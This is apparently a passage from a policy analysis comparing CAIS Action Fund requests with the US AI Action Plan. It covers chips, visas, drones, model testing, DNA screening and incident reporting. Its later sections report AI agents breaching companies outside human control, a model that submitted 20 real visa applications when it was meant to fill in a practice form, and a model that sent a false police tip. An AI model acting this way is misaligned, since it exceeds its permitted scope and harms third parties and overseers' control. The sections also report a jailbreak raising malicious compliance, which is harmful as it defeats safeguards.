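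Domestic chip factories would also make the United States harder to sabotage, because MAIM relies partly on the fragility of the chip supply chain. The Action Fund's deterrence and competitiveness pillars therefore conflict on this point. The United States depends on Taiwan for chips, so it needs domestic production even if that weakens deterrence.

The Action Plan shares the aim, stating that "America must bring semiconductor manufacturing back to U.S. soil". Trump had earlier called for an end to the CHIPS Act, but the plan keeps the Commerce Department office that runs the Act's subsidies and tells it to seek a good return for taxpayers and drop "extraneous policy requirements". It also recommends faster permits for factories and more use of AI in chipmaking. It sets no target for how many AI chips the country should make.

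The larger measures came outside the plan. The July 2025 budget law raised the tax credit for investment in chip factories from 25% to 35%. In August the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, the main American company that both designs and manufactures advanced chips, for $8.9 billion. Most of that money came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received.

In October 2025 Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC showed the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made at TSMC's Arizona factory. A wafer is the silicon disc that is cut into chips. The chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so a blockade of Taiwan could have stopped them even though their wafers were made in Arizona.

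In January 2026, the administration put a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips, exempting those destined for American data centres. A day later, it announced an agreement under which Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States. Chip factories take years to build, so the promised investment will do little for supply in the short term.

### Visas for AI researchers

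Easier immigration for top AI talent fared worst of all the Action Fund's requests. The argument for it is that a small number of scientists have a large influence on AI progress, and many of the best were born abroad. If they cannot work in the United States, some will work for its competitors. Mowshowitz considers the change obviously right and the failure to make it "a massive unforced error".

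The plan contains no recommendation on visas. Its sections on workers cover training Americans, from electricians for data centres to staff who need to use AI. It recommends that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers, but does not mention bringing them from abroad.

Two months later the government raised the cost of the H-1B visa, an important route for skilled workers to work in the US temporarily. On 19 September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B petition, up from a few thousand dollars. The proclamation was to last 12 months unless extended and allowed exemptions in the national interest.

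The effect on AI research is probably uneven. Guidance issued in October 2025 limited the $100,000 fee mainly to workers outside the country, so a foreign student finishing a doctorate at an American university could usually move to an H-1B without it. A leading AI company could afford the fee for a researcher it wanted, but a university or small start-up might not. In December the government changed the H-1B lottery to favour better-paid applicants, which should help highly paid AI researchers. The Action Fund had asked for a "streamlined" path for top talent, but these changes favour people who are already in the country or have wealthy employers.

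### Drones and robots

Advanced AI has limited military use without machines to run it on, and China dominates the manufacture of small drones and many of their parts. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and had to ration its customers to one battery per drone. The Action Fund wanted "guaranteed" supply chains for drones and robots so that a rival could not cut off supplies in a war.

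The Action Plan recommends that a Commerce Department agency convene a meeting of companies and officials to "identify supply chain challenges to American robotics and drone manufacturing". It also recommends investing in new manufacturing technology through existing programmes, but neither measure guarantees any supply.

The government soon went well beyond this on drones. Trump signed an order in June 2025 to promote American drones. In December, the Pentagon set out a programme of about $1 billion to buy small attack drones in large numbers, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand. The same month, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New foreign models could no longer get the approval they need for sale, but models already approved stayed legal.

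The ban reduces dependence on China by closing the market, but American companies still need a source of motors and batteries. In January 2026 the commission exempted, until the start of 2027, drones that the Pentagon had cleared and those with enough American content. The exemption suggests that domestic suppliers were not yet ready to replace foreign ones.

Robotics policy moved more slowly. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. Tariffs would encourage companies to make robots in the United States but would also raise costs for factories that use imported robots, including the factories the government wants for making chips and drones.

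## What government should know about frontier AI, and biosecurity

The Action Fund wanted the government to know more about both American and foreign AI. A government can require developers to report what their models can do, or it can test the models itself. If a company found that its new model gave useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, a reporting rule would require the company to tell officials. Under a testing programme, government biologists would question the model and judge its answers themselves.

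Reporting is cheaper and can start while a model is still in training, but it relies on the company to run good tests and describe the results honestly. Testing gives officials independent evidence, though they need scarce specialists, secure computers and access to the model.

In its summary, the CAIS Action Fund asks for "stronger reporting requirements for developers of frontier AI models" but does not specify what they should report, how often or to whom. The summary contains nothing on biosecurity and no request for government testing, although *Superintelligence Strategy* had included mandatory testing among its legal safeguards.

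### Reporting under the Biden order

When the Action Fund made its request, few reporting requirements were left to strengthen. Two months earlier, Trump had revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model could help someone design a pathogen. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

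The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Critics thought this stretched the Act. In September 2024 BIS, the export control agency, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump could have tried to revive the reports under the same Act, so the Action Fund's request did not necessarily need Congress.

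### The proposal to repurpose the AI Safety Institute

AISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did the government's testing. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, checking among other things how much they could help with biology and cyberattacks. The institute had no power to demand a model or delay its release. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) noted in its own response to the White House, AISI set no regulatory requirements and worked with developers to improve their safety tests.

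The Action Fund suggested "potentially repositioning" AISI to focus on export control enforcement. AISI's engineers could have helped BIS judge whether a location check would work or which chips mattered most for training. The change might also have made the institute more secure in an administration that cared more about competition with China than about AI safety. But export enforcement mostly involves tracing buyers and shipments, and AISI had no experience with that. The suggestion also conflicted with the request for more reporting, because developers would have sent the government more reports while the team best able to check them was working on export controls.

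Other respondents wanted AISI to do more of its existing work. NTI called it "critical" for evaluating risks, including biological ones, and wanted the government to elevate it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, wanted the institute to track biological and cyber risks and evaluate foreign models. IFP wanted the government to be able to evaluate both American and adversary models. The Center for AI Policy asked for national security audits of advanced AI in its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025).

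METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed an option between reporting and government testing. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended formal standards for how and when developers should measure their models' ability to help with weapons development and cyberattacks. Companies would still run the tests, but officials could compare results across companies. The standards would make a reporting rule much more useful, because a company that tests carelessly may have little to report.

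Other comments on the plan made similar recommendations. For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from organisations' responses. Of these, 605 concern evidence of AI's risks, and the recurring ideas include required testing, incident reporting and full funding for a hub of experts such as AISI. On export controls, by contrast, a common request was more money for BIS. IFP's summary of the main themes does not mention moving AISI into export control work.

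### Testing in the Action Plan

The Action Plan gave the renamed institute, CAISI, the testing role that these groups favoured. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with other agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks. According to the plan, American models lead the field, so a danger found in one gives early warning of what adversaries will soon have. LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed the provision and argued that giving the government the staff, expertise and legal powers to guard against such weapons should have bipartisan support.

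CAISI would also examine adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors, security flaws and foreign influence, and compare their capabilities with those of American systems. IFP made a similar request covering both American and adversary models.

The plan does not require developers to report anything. "In partnership" means a company can decline to take part. The closest thing to a reporting measure is a recommendation that NIST and CAISI work with industry on standards for responding to AI failures. Ten months after the plan, NIST and CAISI staff were still "sketching the problem space" in a presentation titled *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026).

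CAISI moved faster on foreign models, publishing an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because the company releases its weights publicly, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model.

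The government has since built more ways to measure models. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. Private test data matters because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the ability being tested. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of tests meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. It was Scale's first benchmark from a partnership with the centre, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls CAISSI.

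Funding has been a persistent weakness. Congress allowed AISI up to $10 million in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the government's present capacity insufficient and proposes an enlarged centre costing $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. Much of the money would go to high-security computing and specialist staff.

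In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose. But Congress would still have to provide the authorised funds in a separate spending bill.

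### AI and biological weapons

The risk of biological attacks is one of the main reasons for wanting government testers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that AI could guide a small group, step by step, through work that once needed a team of trained specialists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much expertise can matter. It had money and scientifically trained members, but the anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was a practically harmless vaccine strain. With help from a capable AI, the cult might have caught the mistake.

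Laboratory work takes practical skill, equipment and materials as well as expert advice, so it is hard to tell from a model's answers to written questions how much AI lowers the overall difficulty. Officials also need to know whether novices who use a model do better in a laboratory than novices with only a search engine, but trials to test this are slow and expensive.

Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, but legitimate virologists need some of the same information. The strategy paper proposes giving sensitive biological capabilities only to users a company has vetted. The CAIS Action Fund's list of policy priorities includes a related measure, "know-your-customer" reporting requirements for providers of advanced AI. These would give officials information about a model's users, whereas the reporting requested in the submission concerns the model's capabilities and risks.

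### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The Action Plan also addresses the biological threat at the point where people buy genetic material. Companies known as synthesis providers make DNA to order. A researcher uploads a sequence, and the provider builds the molecule and ships it. Vaccine and cancer researchers routinely use this service, but it could also let someone obtain genes from a dangerous pathogen without handling a sample.

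A provider that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of genes from known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, a specialist looks at what the gene does, and the provider checks who the customer is, where they work and why they need it. Most flagged orders have an innocent explanation, for example that a university laboratory is studying the disease. If the provider finds none, it can refuse the order and alert the authorities.

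Federal guidance on screening dates from 2010, and providers followed it voluntarily for years. In 2024, under Biden's AI order, OSTP issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen. After Trump revoked the order, NTI asked the White House to keep the screening requirements and update them every two years. On 5 May 2025, Trump instead told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

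The Action Plan appeared less than two weeks before that deadline. It recommends that all institutions with federal research funding use providers that screen both sequences and customers, and that the government enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommends that OSTP help providers share data about suspicious customers. OSTP then missed the August deadline, so the old framework's status was unresolved and there were no rules for the tougher enforcement to apply to.

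Even a prompt replacement would have left gaps, because the requirement is tied to federal research funding, which a terrorist is unlikely to have. Providers that want business from universities would have a good reason to screen every order, but providers with only private customers could ignore the requirement, as could providers abroad.

A buyer could also divide an order among several providers so that none of them sees anything suspicious. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* proposes a shared database of orders to catch this. An independent body would run the database, and providers could not see each other's orders, which would protect customers' commercial secrets. The centre, which also sent OSTP its *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (2025), warns that Congress would probably need to pay for the system. The Action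 Plan's narrower recommendation covers only sharing data to find bad customers, who may have given each provider a different name.

AI may make screening by comparison with known threats less reliable. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. The result suggests that screening will need regular updates as design tools improve, which NTI had already argued on more general grounds.

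Screening also doesn't stop a person who gets a pathogen from nature or a laboratory and asks an AI model how to grow it. To prevent this, the government depends on safeguards in the model and on tests of whether they work. The plan therefore recommends that CAISI, security agencies and research institutions build such tests and keep them up to date. The Johns Hopkins centre commended this recommendation.

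### From voluntary tests to the Super Intelligence Force

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing AI models' hacking capabilities, weeks after AI agents acting outside human control breached companies. Developers can choose whether to take part. A month later the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge how demanding the tests were.

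By then the Action Fund wanted much more than reports. On 16 September it joined 19 other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI (2026)). The signatories asked for safety standards that the government would set and enforce, and for AI model audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

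The White House chose a looser arrangement. In September the chief executives of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump, which he called "morally binding". To carry it out, he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, the kind of self-regulation the letter's signatories had opposed. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority.

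The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

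One case that prompted this work involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the episode itself. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then told developers they must disclose such incidents immediately.

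The day after the task force met, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. The agencies recommend that companies keep tamper-resistant logs, look for the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Companies can also report near-misses, which may reveal a recurring weakness before it causes harm.

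This is the closest that federal policy has come to the Action Fund's reporting request, though nothing connects it to the submission. The Action Fund wanted officials to see "emerging capabilities and potential risks", whereas an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. A model that could help make a bioweapon might never cause an incident during testing, so a company required to report only incidents might never have to mention it.

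A company also cannot report an incident until it detects it. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the department in early October, so under an order to disclose incidents immediately, the department would have learned of it at most a couple of weeks sooner.

California already has a binding reporting law, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which the Action Fund had co-sponsored. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries give California some of the information about capabilities that developers still give federal officials only voluntarily.

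The White House has preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing law clearly covers rogue agents. The threat of lawsuits can also discourage companies from reporting incidents, because a plaintiff or regulator could use a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, as evidence. In November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article from the software company Emergent. Such protection could lead to more reports, but if it is too broad, a careless company could escape a penalty by reporting its own failure.
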